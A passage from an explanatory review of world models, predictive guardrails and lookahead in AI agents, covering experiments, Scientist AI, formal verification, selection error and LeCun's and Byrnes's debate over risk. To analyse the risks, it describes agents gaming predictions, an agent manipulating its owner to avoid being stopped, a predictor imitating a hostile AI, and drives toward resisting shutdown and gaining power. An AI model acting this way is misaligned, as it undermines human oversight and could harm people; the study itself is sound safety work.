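| | Compulsory | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% |
| | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% |
| | Compulsory | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% |

In the workflows, compulsory checks made all four agents safer, by 3 to 10 points, but lowered completion for GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra. In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. Some of the household differences are probably noise, since GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell by 5.5 points when advice was available, even though it never asked for any.

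Advice had no consistent effect when agents could choose whether to request it. They asked for a prediction in fewer than half of the workflow runs and at most 16% of the household runs, like the agents that seldom used an optional simulator. In the workflows, they changed the action about 90% of the time after receiving advice, but an unsafe action became a safe one at most 20% of the time.

Advice may even have made the Qwen agent less safe. Its workflow safety score fell by 3 to 6 points with each of the three world models the researchers tried. A possible cause, suggested by records of the agents' reasoning, is that they sometimes took a forecast of zero risk as permission. In one run, an agent had already drafted a compliance report when it asked for a prediction. The world model predicted no violation and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.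 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026) point out that an evaluation is worth less if the evaluator is not independent of what it evaluates. This is a particular concern when the same model serves as both agent and world model. However, switching the Qwen agent to a different world model did not help, and compulsory checks improved safety by only 3 or 4 points after the switch, instead of 8.

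Compulsory checks also raised average token use to about 850,000 per workflow task, 6.3 times the figure with no prediction, and to about 141,000 per household task, 3.2 times the figure with no prediction. Unlike SafePred, these checks did not help agents finish their tasks. The newer agents already completed more than 80% of the workflow requirements, so they had less need for advice on how to proceed.

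### Predictions several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately, using seven world models and recordings of finished runs. Given the history and the next action, each model predicted whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The tests went up to six actions ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks.

Overall accuracy was often high, but when most actions are safe, a model can score well and still miss most of the risky ones. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags two of them and nothing else. It is 92% accurate, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 20%. In several cases, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy hardly changed. The models also became worse at naming the rule the agent would break. Recall stayed comparatively stable for the trained world model Qwen-AgentWorld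 when it judged later actions directly instead of simulating the steps in between.

This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to predict delayed harm, although the test was harder in one respect than a guardrail's actual task. To judge the sixth action, the model also has to predict what the agent will do before then. A guardrail that warns against upgrading Python has to predict that the upgrade will break other programs, but not which action will reveal the problem.

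### What corrupted predictions show

If accurate predictions make agents safer, corrupting the predictions should make the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues tried five kinds of corruption with the compulsory check. Four mainly affected the explanation, by removing it, damaging its key words, or replacing it with unrelated text or filler. The fifth reversed the prediction, so the guardrail blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. In a further test, the guardrail ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result instead of a prediction.

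These are the workflow scores for safety and completion:

| Guardrail | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Real results from a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With an unrelated explanation, the Qwen agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed a similar pattern with three of the corrupted explanations, but Gemini became both less safe and less successful with the same three.

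Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not use predictions faithfully. But the four corrupted explanations left the risk judgement intact, so the guardrail could still block actions flagged as risky. For Qwen and GLM, the gains in safety therefore seem to come from the block itself rather than from the agent understanding what would go wrong. The explanation mainly helps the agent find another way to finish the task. SafePred's results fit this, since removing its explanations on the tasks with long-term risks left compliance at 100% but cut success to 16%.

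Reversing the guardrail's predictions can raise the safety score for the wrong reason. Most proposed actions are safe, so the reversed guardrail blocks most of them, and the agent has few chances to break a rule. Gemini got a perfect safety score this way, but its completion score was 4.7.

The normal predictions must still have contained useful information, because with Qwen they improved safety by 8.3 points and lowered completion by only 1.2, which would be hard to achieve by blocking actions indiscriminately. Zhao and colleagues did not test a guardrail that blocked the same share of actions at random. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on blocking the right actions.

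Gemini was much safer when given the real results of actions instead of relying on its own predictions, without completing fewer tasks. Real results did not help Qwen or GLM in the same way, so prediction errors are probably not their main problem. Checking each action separately can miss harm that depends on several actions together, and the check covers only what the rules mention.

A guardrail can fail even when it predicts the danger. In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip could not be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model predicted the same hazard but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the pour. A dangerous action may only need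 to be allowed once, so repeated proposals give an inconsistent guardrail more chances to make a mistake.

### A predictor without goals

The guardrails so far all use ordinary language models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider this acceptable only in the short term. They worry that because language models learn by imitating people, more capable ones could acquire human-like goals and deceive their users, and then could not be trusted to check other systems.

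Their alternative, Scientist AI, would be non-agentic: it would answer questions but have no goals or means of acting on its own. Its world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they fit. Its inference machine then uses many theories at once to estimate the probability of an answer. If a shop's website promises free returns, an ordinary language model may simply repeat the promise. Scientist AI would treat the promise as something the shop wrote and separately estimate whether it is true.

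Used as a guardrail, Scientist AI would generate several plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues would use a stricter threshold when the estimate itself is uncertain. Suppose a user has forbidden an agent to spend more than $40, and a $38 kettle comes with a free trial that later costs $10 a month. The purchase is within the limit if the rule covers only today's charge, but not if it includes later ones. The guardrail would reject the purchase unless it assigned the second reading a low probability.

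The obvious worry is that a system trained only to predict could still develop goals. Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways this might happen:

- **Influencing the world to be right.** People act on predictions, so a system rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. The proposed training therefore uses a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happens after an answer.
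- **Self-fulfilling predictions.** A forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. If several answers would each come true once published, the system is in effect choosing between outcomes. Bengio and colleagues would ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and have a second copy of the system check whether releasing it could do harm.
- **Plans that span several questions.** An agent usually needs to remember its goals and situation. Scientist AI would start afresh with each question.
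- **Theories with hidden goals.** A theory could fit the data and also contain instructions to pursue some aim. But simpler theories receive more weight, and each additional bit of description halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. The added instructions might also make its predictions worse.

These replies are plausible, but they mostly describe an ideal system. The guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited computing power, and a real system would approximate the calculation with a neural network. The paper says that the question of unexpected goals needs more research. It also accepts that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answers and reporting the results, so security and regulation would still be necessary.

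Bengio and colleagues also do not promise that the guardrail would make every agent safe. A capable agent with conflicting instructions might find an action that satisfies a rule only under a strained interpretation, and they are unsure how well the guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals. Deliberate manipulation can also distort a world model's predictions, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

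### Proving that an action is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get stronger assurance than a risk estimate from a trained model. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

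"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model, and at level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, experts have fully checked the model's account of cause and effect, and at level 4 a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. At level 5, a proof holds in every possible world, so it needs no particular model. SafePred's world model would be at level 1, and it comes with no proof.

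A proof is only as good as the world model behind it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If errors are independent, a world model that makes one error per thousand steps has about a 90% chance of predicting 100 steps without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of predicting 1,000. Current language world models are far less accurate than this when predicting what happens on websites.

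Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a safety guarantee. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, they argue that an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model.

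The last reply suggests that an accurate model could exist, but not that people will have one they can inspect. Richens and colleagues raise the same problem, since agents may become capable faster than people can learn to model what they do. They think their theorem may offer a solution, because people could extract a world model from the agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But the theorem guarantees little about rare events and nothing about irreversible changes, so an extracted model could omit the accidents that a guardrail most needs to predict.

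The specification may be just as difficult to write. Engineers already prove that aircraft controllers and robots stay within safe limits, because they can describe both the system and the limits precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One option is to forbid only advice that the AI believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what the AI believes.

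## How lookahead changes the risks an agent poses

Guardrails use predictions to stop harmful actions, but the same predictions can help an agent carry out a harmful plan. Lookahead can also introduce mistakes, because an agent that compares many imagined outcomes tends to pick one that its scorer has overrated. The overall effect on safety depends on the simulator, the scorer, where the goal comes from, and whether people can read the forecasts.

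### Better forecasts help any goal

A world model's forecasts don't usually depend on the task, so predicting which orders a shop will accept helps an agent test stolen cards as well as buy a kettle.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured how much forecasts improve an agent's choices. It used 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, the simulated household, each with four possible actions and a known best choice. Three open language models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often when they first saw the real result of each action. Seeing their own forecasts instead made almost no difference. Forecasts from another model helped only if that model knew more. Llama-8B gained 5.0 points from Qwen-27B's forecasts, while Gemma-31B, which was already about as good as Qwen-27B, gained nothing.

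A simulator therefore helps an agent most when it contains knowledge the agent lacks. The tasks in this experiment were harmless, but the set-up does not depend on that, so good forecasts would presumably help with harmful tasks too.

Forecasts of people are more worrying. An agent could predict how its owner would react to several versions of a progress report, then send the one least likely to make the owner stop it. This risk is still theoretical. The seven domains that the Qwen team's world models imitate are all kinds of software, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a hybrid agent can predict people. Language models may still predict people well, since their training text is mostly by and about people.

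### What could go wrong with a powerful predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are fairly hopeful about predictors much more capable than today's. They think a system trained to predict is less likely than other AI systems to end up with a different, hidden goal, because prediction is a simple objective. They worry mostly about what happens when people use an accurate predictor carelessly.

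A hybrid agent's predictor learns to forecast what its sensors will show, $o_{t+1}$, which may differ from what is true. If a planner looks for a future in which a camera still shows a diamond in its vault, it might choose one in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. Similarly, an agent that scores predicted web pages might prefer an action that makes the page display $38 while the shop charges $52. Hubinger and colleagues think that planning directly on such forecasts would probably require access to the predictor's information about the real situation, and nobody has a reliable way to get it.

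Another concern is that the predictor may predict the output of a different AI system, and a hostile one in particular. If someone asks for an exceptionally strong chess game from 2022, the best prediction is a game played by a computer, because people don't play that well. Likewise, if someone asks for a complete solution to AI safety dated next year, the predictor has to work out who could have written it. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to a hostile AI system already existing, and assumes that such a system would certainly publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. Suppose it also gives human researchers a 0.1% chance of finding a real solution in time. The probability that the hostile system wrote the text is then

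$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why asking for something very unlikely can be riskier than asking for something ordinary. A fair imitation of a manipulative text could do harm even if the predictor is neither hostile nor very intelligent. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only for work that people could plausibly have done, or describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely to exist. They do not expect these methods to work for abilities far beyond those of any human group.

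Like Bengio and colleagues, they worry that a predictor may influence the world to make its predictions come true. They add that training data cannot settle whether a predictor will take its own influence into account, because its predictions had no effect on the data. The predictor might also conclude that its data come from a simulation, and its beliefs about who is running the simulation could then affect its predictions.

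Nearly all of this is argument. The main observation supporting it is that GPT-3.5 ended an article it wrote about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". This shows only that a language model can attribute its own text to an AI, and further training may have made GPT-3.5 more likely to do so.

Current hybrid agents mostly use predictions of ordinary events, such as the result of a click, so the worry about hostile authors hardly applies to them yet. Longer searches could make it more relevant, because keeping only the most successful of many rollouts is a little like prompting the predictor for an unlikely success.

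### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose an agent has several equally good plans. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The agent picks the highest score, which belongs to the plan with the largest error. On average, that plan is overrated by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n)\big].$$

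Suppose an agent picks the highest-scored of three equally good plans, and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the chosen plan's score will exceed its true value by $3\sigma/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about $0.85\sigma$. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. It happens even when the scorer is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero before the agent chooses.

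The last column of this table covers a different kind of error. It assumes that one plan in a hundred has a flaw that the simulator misses, and that this flaw makes the plan score higher than any sound plan.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner | Chance that the winner has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 3% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 10% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | over 99.9% |

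The first kind of error is mainly a problem for an agent that trusts its scores. The overrating is smaller when plans differ in quality. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) show that with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

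A larger search can still find better plans. If the plans' true values and the errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the best-scoring of 100 plans is better than the average plan by about $1.77\sigma$, and its score overstates its true value by the same amount. With errors of this kind, more search never makes the chosen plan worse on average.

A larger search makes the agent more likely to find a rare flaw in its world model. Real planners seem to have this problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that search inside learned world models on three simulated tasks. Longer searches cut the predicted cost of the chosen plan by a factor of 30 to 200, while its true cost fell at first and then rose. On the Wall task, the success rate fell from 56% after 11 rounds of search to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The declines on the other two tasks were much smaller,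 from 68% to 64% and from 80% to 77%.

Limiting the search to actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. On Wall, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and the limit reduced this to 37%. On the Cube task, the limit made no difference because the faulty plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. *CriticJEPA* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated maze, where extra optimisation mainly improved the model's score for the plan rather than the result of carrying it out.

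These planners adjust their actions over many rounds, whereas a typical web agent compares about five proposals from a language model. Selection error is therefore probably a minor problem for today's web agents. It could become a major one if developers make simulation efficient enough to search thousands of plans.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

The scores can also fail to match what people want, even when the forecast is right. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from comparisons of two answers and then scores new ones. Picking the highest-scoring of many generated answers is the same kind of selection as lookahead, applied to finished text.

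Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured the effect of making this selection stronger. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its judgements. As they selected answers more strongly with the second model, the answers' gold-standard score rose at first, then fell. Reinforcement learning against the second model had the same effect.

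Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the true gain depends on the amount of training data. In their simplified model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain over a random answer is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. $K$ measures how strong the selection is, and equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for the best of $N$ answers.

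Suppose $p$ is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the limit is about $2.3\sigma$, and choosing among more than about 34 answers cannot raise it. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about $4.2\sigma$, which takes roughly 16,000 answers to reach. So 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Any rise in the score beyond the limit is overrating.

The experiments fit this pattern well. Aouad and colleagues varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Another language model again supplied the "true" quality, so the result needs to be checked against human judgments. Nobody has shown the same curve for web agents' scorers, but the selection works in the same way.

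How dangerous an agent is depends partly on whether its simulator or its scorer is wrong. An agent that picks a plan because its simulator is wrong will usually fail, whatever its goal, which makes it less able to pursue a harmful one. If the simulator is right and the scorer is wrong, the plan works, and the agent competently does something its owner did not want. Better simulators reduce the first problem and may worsen the second. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to become more serious with long-running agents. They cite a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect objective over many possible outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe.

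Rare errors in guardrails also add up over many plans. A guardrail that wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans has a 63% chance of approving at least one of 100 such plans, if its errors are independent.

One remedy is pessimism, which *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes as a standard defence when an agent learns from recorded data. The agent lowers a plan's score when the forecast is uncertain. For example, suppose plans are worth 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Plan A scores 0.8 with a typical error of 0.1, and Plan B scores 0.9 with a typical error of 0.4. The best estimate moves each score towards the average according to its reliability:

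$$A: 0.5 + \tfrac{0.04}{0.04+0.01}\times 0.3 = 0.74, \qquad B: 0.5 + \tfrac{0.04}{0.04+0.16}\times 0.4 = 0.58.$$

With this correction, Plan A is ahead. The correction works only if the agent has a rough estimate of how unreliable each score is, which is hard to get when the simulator gives wrong predictions with high confidence. Running the same simulation several times and averaging the results, as WebDreamer does, reduces random error but not errors that recur in every run. Such recurring errors can also mislead agents that train inside a simulator.

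### A goal that people can read or replace

In a modular agent, the goal is separate from the world model. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a robot planner that takes its goal as a written instruction. The planner predicts the outcome of each of twelve candidate motions as a vector and picks the motion whose vector is closest to the instruction's vector. Changing the instruction changes what the robot does, without retraining.

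This lets an owner read the goal and correct it, but anyone else with access can change it just as easily. An ordinary language-model agent also takes its task from a prompt, but its training may have taught it to refuse some tasks. A scorer that only measures how well a predicted future matches an instruction has no mechanism for refusing, so a developer would have to add a guardrail. This argument rests on the design, since the robot experiments did not test misuse.

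A readable goal also doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it correctly. With one of the vector models tested in *Grounded World Model*, the robot succeeded at 76% of its test tasks. When the researchers replaced its predictions with the real futures, success rose only to 88%, so at least half of the failures had some cause other than bad predictions. Errors in matching a future to a sentence may be one such cause. LeCun's design likewise puts the objective in a separate module, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that choosing a safe objective is an unsolved problem.

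The separation is weaker when one network does several jobs. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) writes down the rules of a game, a book of strategy and its judgement of each position. People can read all three. But one language model writes and uses them, and reinforcement learning also changes its weights, so some of the agent's aims may be in the weights and not in the text. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that combined designs blur the boundaries between prediction, evaluation and action, and that a fault in a shared part can affect all three at once.

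Chen and Chen may have found an example of this. In 86% of cases where an action was impossible, Llama-8B's forecast described it as having worked, usually by describing its intended effect. The two larger models did so about a quarter of the time. Ignorance of the game's rules could explain some of these errors, but the forecasts seem to have reflected what the action was meant to do as well as what it was likely to do. Replacing the written goal would not remove such a bias.

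### Readable and hidden forecasts

WebDreamer's forecasts are sentences, so an overseer can read that a click will "place the order" before the agent clicks. MuZero and Dreamer predict internal vectors, which a reader can't interpret. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that such vectors may also compress or omit information about hazards.

An agent built on a language model can still make forecasts that people can't read. The predictor in *LaLa-World* (2026) is built on a language model and accepts actions in words, such as "move slightly left", but it predicts future states as vectors. *LaLa-World* uses vectors because trying out many sequences of actions then takes less computation. This advantage matters most for agents that search a lot, which are also the agents most exposed to selection error.

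Researchers can recover some information from vectors. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared small language models that reason in text with ones that reason in vectors. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and tried to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The most consistent detector for both kinds of model was a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. On mathematics questions, reading the written reasoning could work as well as the probe, but only the models that reasoned in text produced any. It was less useful on common-sense questions.

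Hidden reasoning is therefore not always harder to monitor. However, the probes learned from labelled examples of one known behaviour, in models with about a billion parameters. An overseer reading a written plan might notice a danger that nobody had thought to train a probe for. The experiment also tested reasoning rather than forecasts of an environment, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden rollouts.

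### Does the written forecast drive the action?

Reading an agent's forecast is most useful if the forecast influences what the agent does. Chen and Chen tested for this influence in an agent that worked like WebDreamer, with a scorer that read a note containing a forecast for each possible action. They edited the notes and kept everything else fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

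| Note about each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own forecasts, swapped between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Real results, with success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Real results | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True notes improved the choices, and false ones made them worse. The models' own forecasts added nothing, because they mostly repeated information the scorer already used.

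Over whole tasks, the forecasts raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with real results (88.8%). Yet about two-thirds of the objects the model expected to find were not there, and a note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the forecasts worked mainly as reminders. This suggests that some of the improvement in lookahead experiments may come from giving the scorer relevant knowledge rather than from accurate prediction.

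A forecast that repeats what the model already believes is still useful to an overseer, who cannot otherwise see those beliefs. It is a better guide to what the agent expects than to what will happen. However, the experiment covers only three open models in one text environment, and the result depends on a separate scorer that reads the forecast. The agents that received a guardrail's predictions used them much less consistently.

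The link is looser when one model reasons and then acts. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically became fixed about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the text after the preference settles may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

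But the reasoning did affect the model's moves. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move tended to follow the inserted text, while editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. A late announcement also makes little difference if a guardrail reads the text before the agent acts. In three more worrying cases, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall and moved that way, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. A correct forecast alone would not have prevented those mistakes.

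An overseer may not need to know exactly how the text leads to the action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that detecting a behaviour and explaining it are different problems. In one case study, a monitor could tell when a misleading hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change. In another, on security flaws in code, internal signals influenced the model's output, yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Developers who rely on readable forecasts for safety would therefore need to test both whether editing a forecast changes the action and whether someone reading the forecasts catches the harmful actions.

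## Whether danger is likelier from combining paradigms or from replacing language models

A world model can make an agent better at pursuing any goal, good or bad, so it matters which kind of AI system first becomes very good at long tasks and how likely that system is to have goals that people did not intend. LeCun and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both expect that system to be something other than a language model. LeCun thinks it will be controllable, while Byrnes thinks it could cause human extinction. Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain makes decisions, argued in 2023 that the danger might come sooner from language models with extra parts attached. Language-model agents have already broken into other organisations' computers.

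### Three routes to dangerous agency

An AI system could come to pursue unintended goals competently over many steps in at least three ways:

- **Replacement.** A new architecture displaces language models. It learns a world model from video or from its own experience, and plans with it.
- **Combination.** A language model gains a separate world model, which the agent or its software queries while it works.
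- **Further training.** A language model becomes competent enough through more training alone. Whatever it knows about the effects of its actions stays in its weights.

Replacing language models is a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to a family tree, in which a future general AI could share a recent or distant ancestor with today's chatbots. A "new paradigm" could therefore be anything from a different training method to an algorithm nobody has thought of yet. The future AI would very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning too.

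The border between combination and further training causes more trouble, because one network can learn both to act and to predict. A narrow definition counts an agent as a combination only if something queries a world model while the agent works. A broad definition also counts agents that learned to predict environments, or practised inside a simulator, during training. Here is how the two definitions sort some of the systems from earlier sections:

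| System | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer, which simulates each click before acting | Combination | Combination |
| An agent trained in DreamGym, then used without it | Further training | Combination |
| The Qwen model that practised next-state prediction before being tested as an agent | Further training | Combination |
| An agent trained on ordinary records of actions and responses | Further training | Arguably a combination |

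Under the broad definition, the combination view is almost automatically correct, because nearly every modern agent has learned something from records of actions and their results. Under the narrow definition, experiments could settle the disagreement, so the rest of this section uses that one. It still leaves borderline cases, such as an agent that writes its own forecast before every action.

It also helps to separate two things people disagree about. For each route $r$, let $a_r$ be the chance that it is the first to produce an agent capable of escaping human control, and $d_r$ the chance that such an agent would pursue goals people did not intend. The danger from that route is then

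$$P_r = a_r \times d_r.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that further training has a 60% chance of getting there first and the other two routes have 20% each. Suppose also that the chance of unintended goals is 10% for further training, 15% for a combination and 40% for a replacement. Multiplying the two chances for each route gives 6%, 3% and 8%, so replacement contributes the most risk even though it is only a third as likely as further training to come first. Someone can therefore think replacement unlikely and still worry about it most. If they raised the 10% to 20% after reading about the incidents of 2026, further training would contribute 12% and become the largest risk. LeCun gives replacement a high chance of coming first and a very low chance of unintended goals. Byrnes puts both chances high.

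### LeCun's case for replacement

LeCun accepts that language models are useful, but not that they will lead to human-level AI. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*), he said that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, yet a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

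His explanation is that language is easier to predict than the physical world. Next-word prediction works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most real-world information is harder to predict. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract state and predicts the next one, without predicting every pixel. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that a robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

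LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop this idea. AMI aims to build general world models that take actions as input, and hopes they will eventually predict the results of abstract plans as well as physical movements. It does not plan to earn revenue yet, so there is little to test its claims against.

The driving example is weaker evidence against language models than it seems, because systems that are not language models also need far more experience than a teenager to learn to drive. Waymo's self-driving system, which learns from driving and simulated practice, has travelled more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. LeCun may be right that JEPA would need less experience, but the example does not show it.

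There is also some evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence can produce a world model. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In another study, models learned to give nearly perfect driving directions for New York City, but the maps they had implicitly learned contained impossible routes. Language models can evidently learn a usable world model in some settings, but good performance alone does not show that they have, because a model can also perform well with a badly distorted one.

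Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, his argument is only somewhat reassuring about risk. He says language models do well at programming, and an agent can do a great deal of damage with only a computer.

### A planner with built-in costs

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches a complete agent. It has a perception module, a world model, and a planner that searches for actions with low predicted costs. The costs come from two sources. The intrinsic cost, IC, works like pain or hunger, and developers fix it in advance. A trainable critic, TC, learns to anticipate future costs. With $\hat s_{t+k}$ for the predicted state $k$ steps ahead, the planner roughly does the following:

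$$\min_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+K-1}} \ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\mathrm{IC}(\hat s_{t+k}) + \mathrm{TC}(\hat s_{t+k})\big].$$

This is the same lookahead that WebDreamer does, except that the agent seeks low costs instead of high scores. The main difference is that a language model no longer fills every role.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects LeCun's descriptions of the intrinsic cost. A robot could have costs for damage and low battery, and drives to explore and to seek people's company and praise. It could also find people's pain unpleasant. Some costs would act as guardrails, such as one that rises when the robot is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool. Because the intrinsic cost module also scores predicted states, the robot could avoid such situations in advance, much as a predictive guardrail blocks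 a purchase before the agent makes it.

LeCun wants to prevent both learning and outside interference from changing the intrinsic cost. This would stop a good set of costs from drifting, but it would also preserve a bad set.

### Why Byrnes thinks the design is unsafe

Byrnes argues that several of these drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. If it is curious, it has a reason to prevent people from limiting what it can explore. Very different goals can give an agent reasons to gain power, stay switched on and stop people from changing its goals, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and even a wish to design better solar cells creates similar incentives.

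The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes imagines one way to build them. People label video frames according to whether someone nearby looks happy, is praising the robot, or is in pain. Developers train a neural network to reproduce the labels and make it part of the intrinsic cost. The robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them drugs that make them praise it.

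Two parts of the agent would have to handle situations unlike any in their training. The network would have to score scenes that nobody had labelled, and the critic would have to estimate the cost of plans that nobody had tried. The planner makes this harder because it searches for plans that score well, and so tends to find ones that are wrongly scored as good. The same selection problem causes web agents to overrate their best-looking plans, but this agent might be able to invent new technology.

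Byrnes says he is guessing how LeCun would implement the social drives. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to him, suggests changes to the design that might address the problems. Byrnes also thinks a solution is possible in principle, because human brains somehow produce kindness. His criticism is that nobody knows how to write the cost functions that would make such an agent safe, which is a serious gap in a design whose safety depends on them.

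### Brain-like AI as the main threat

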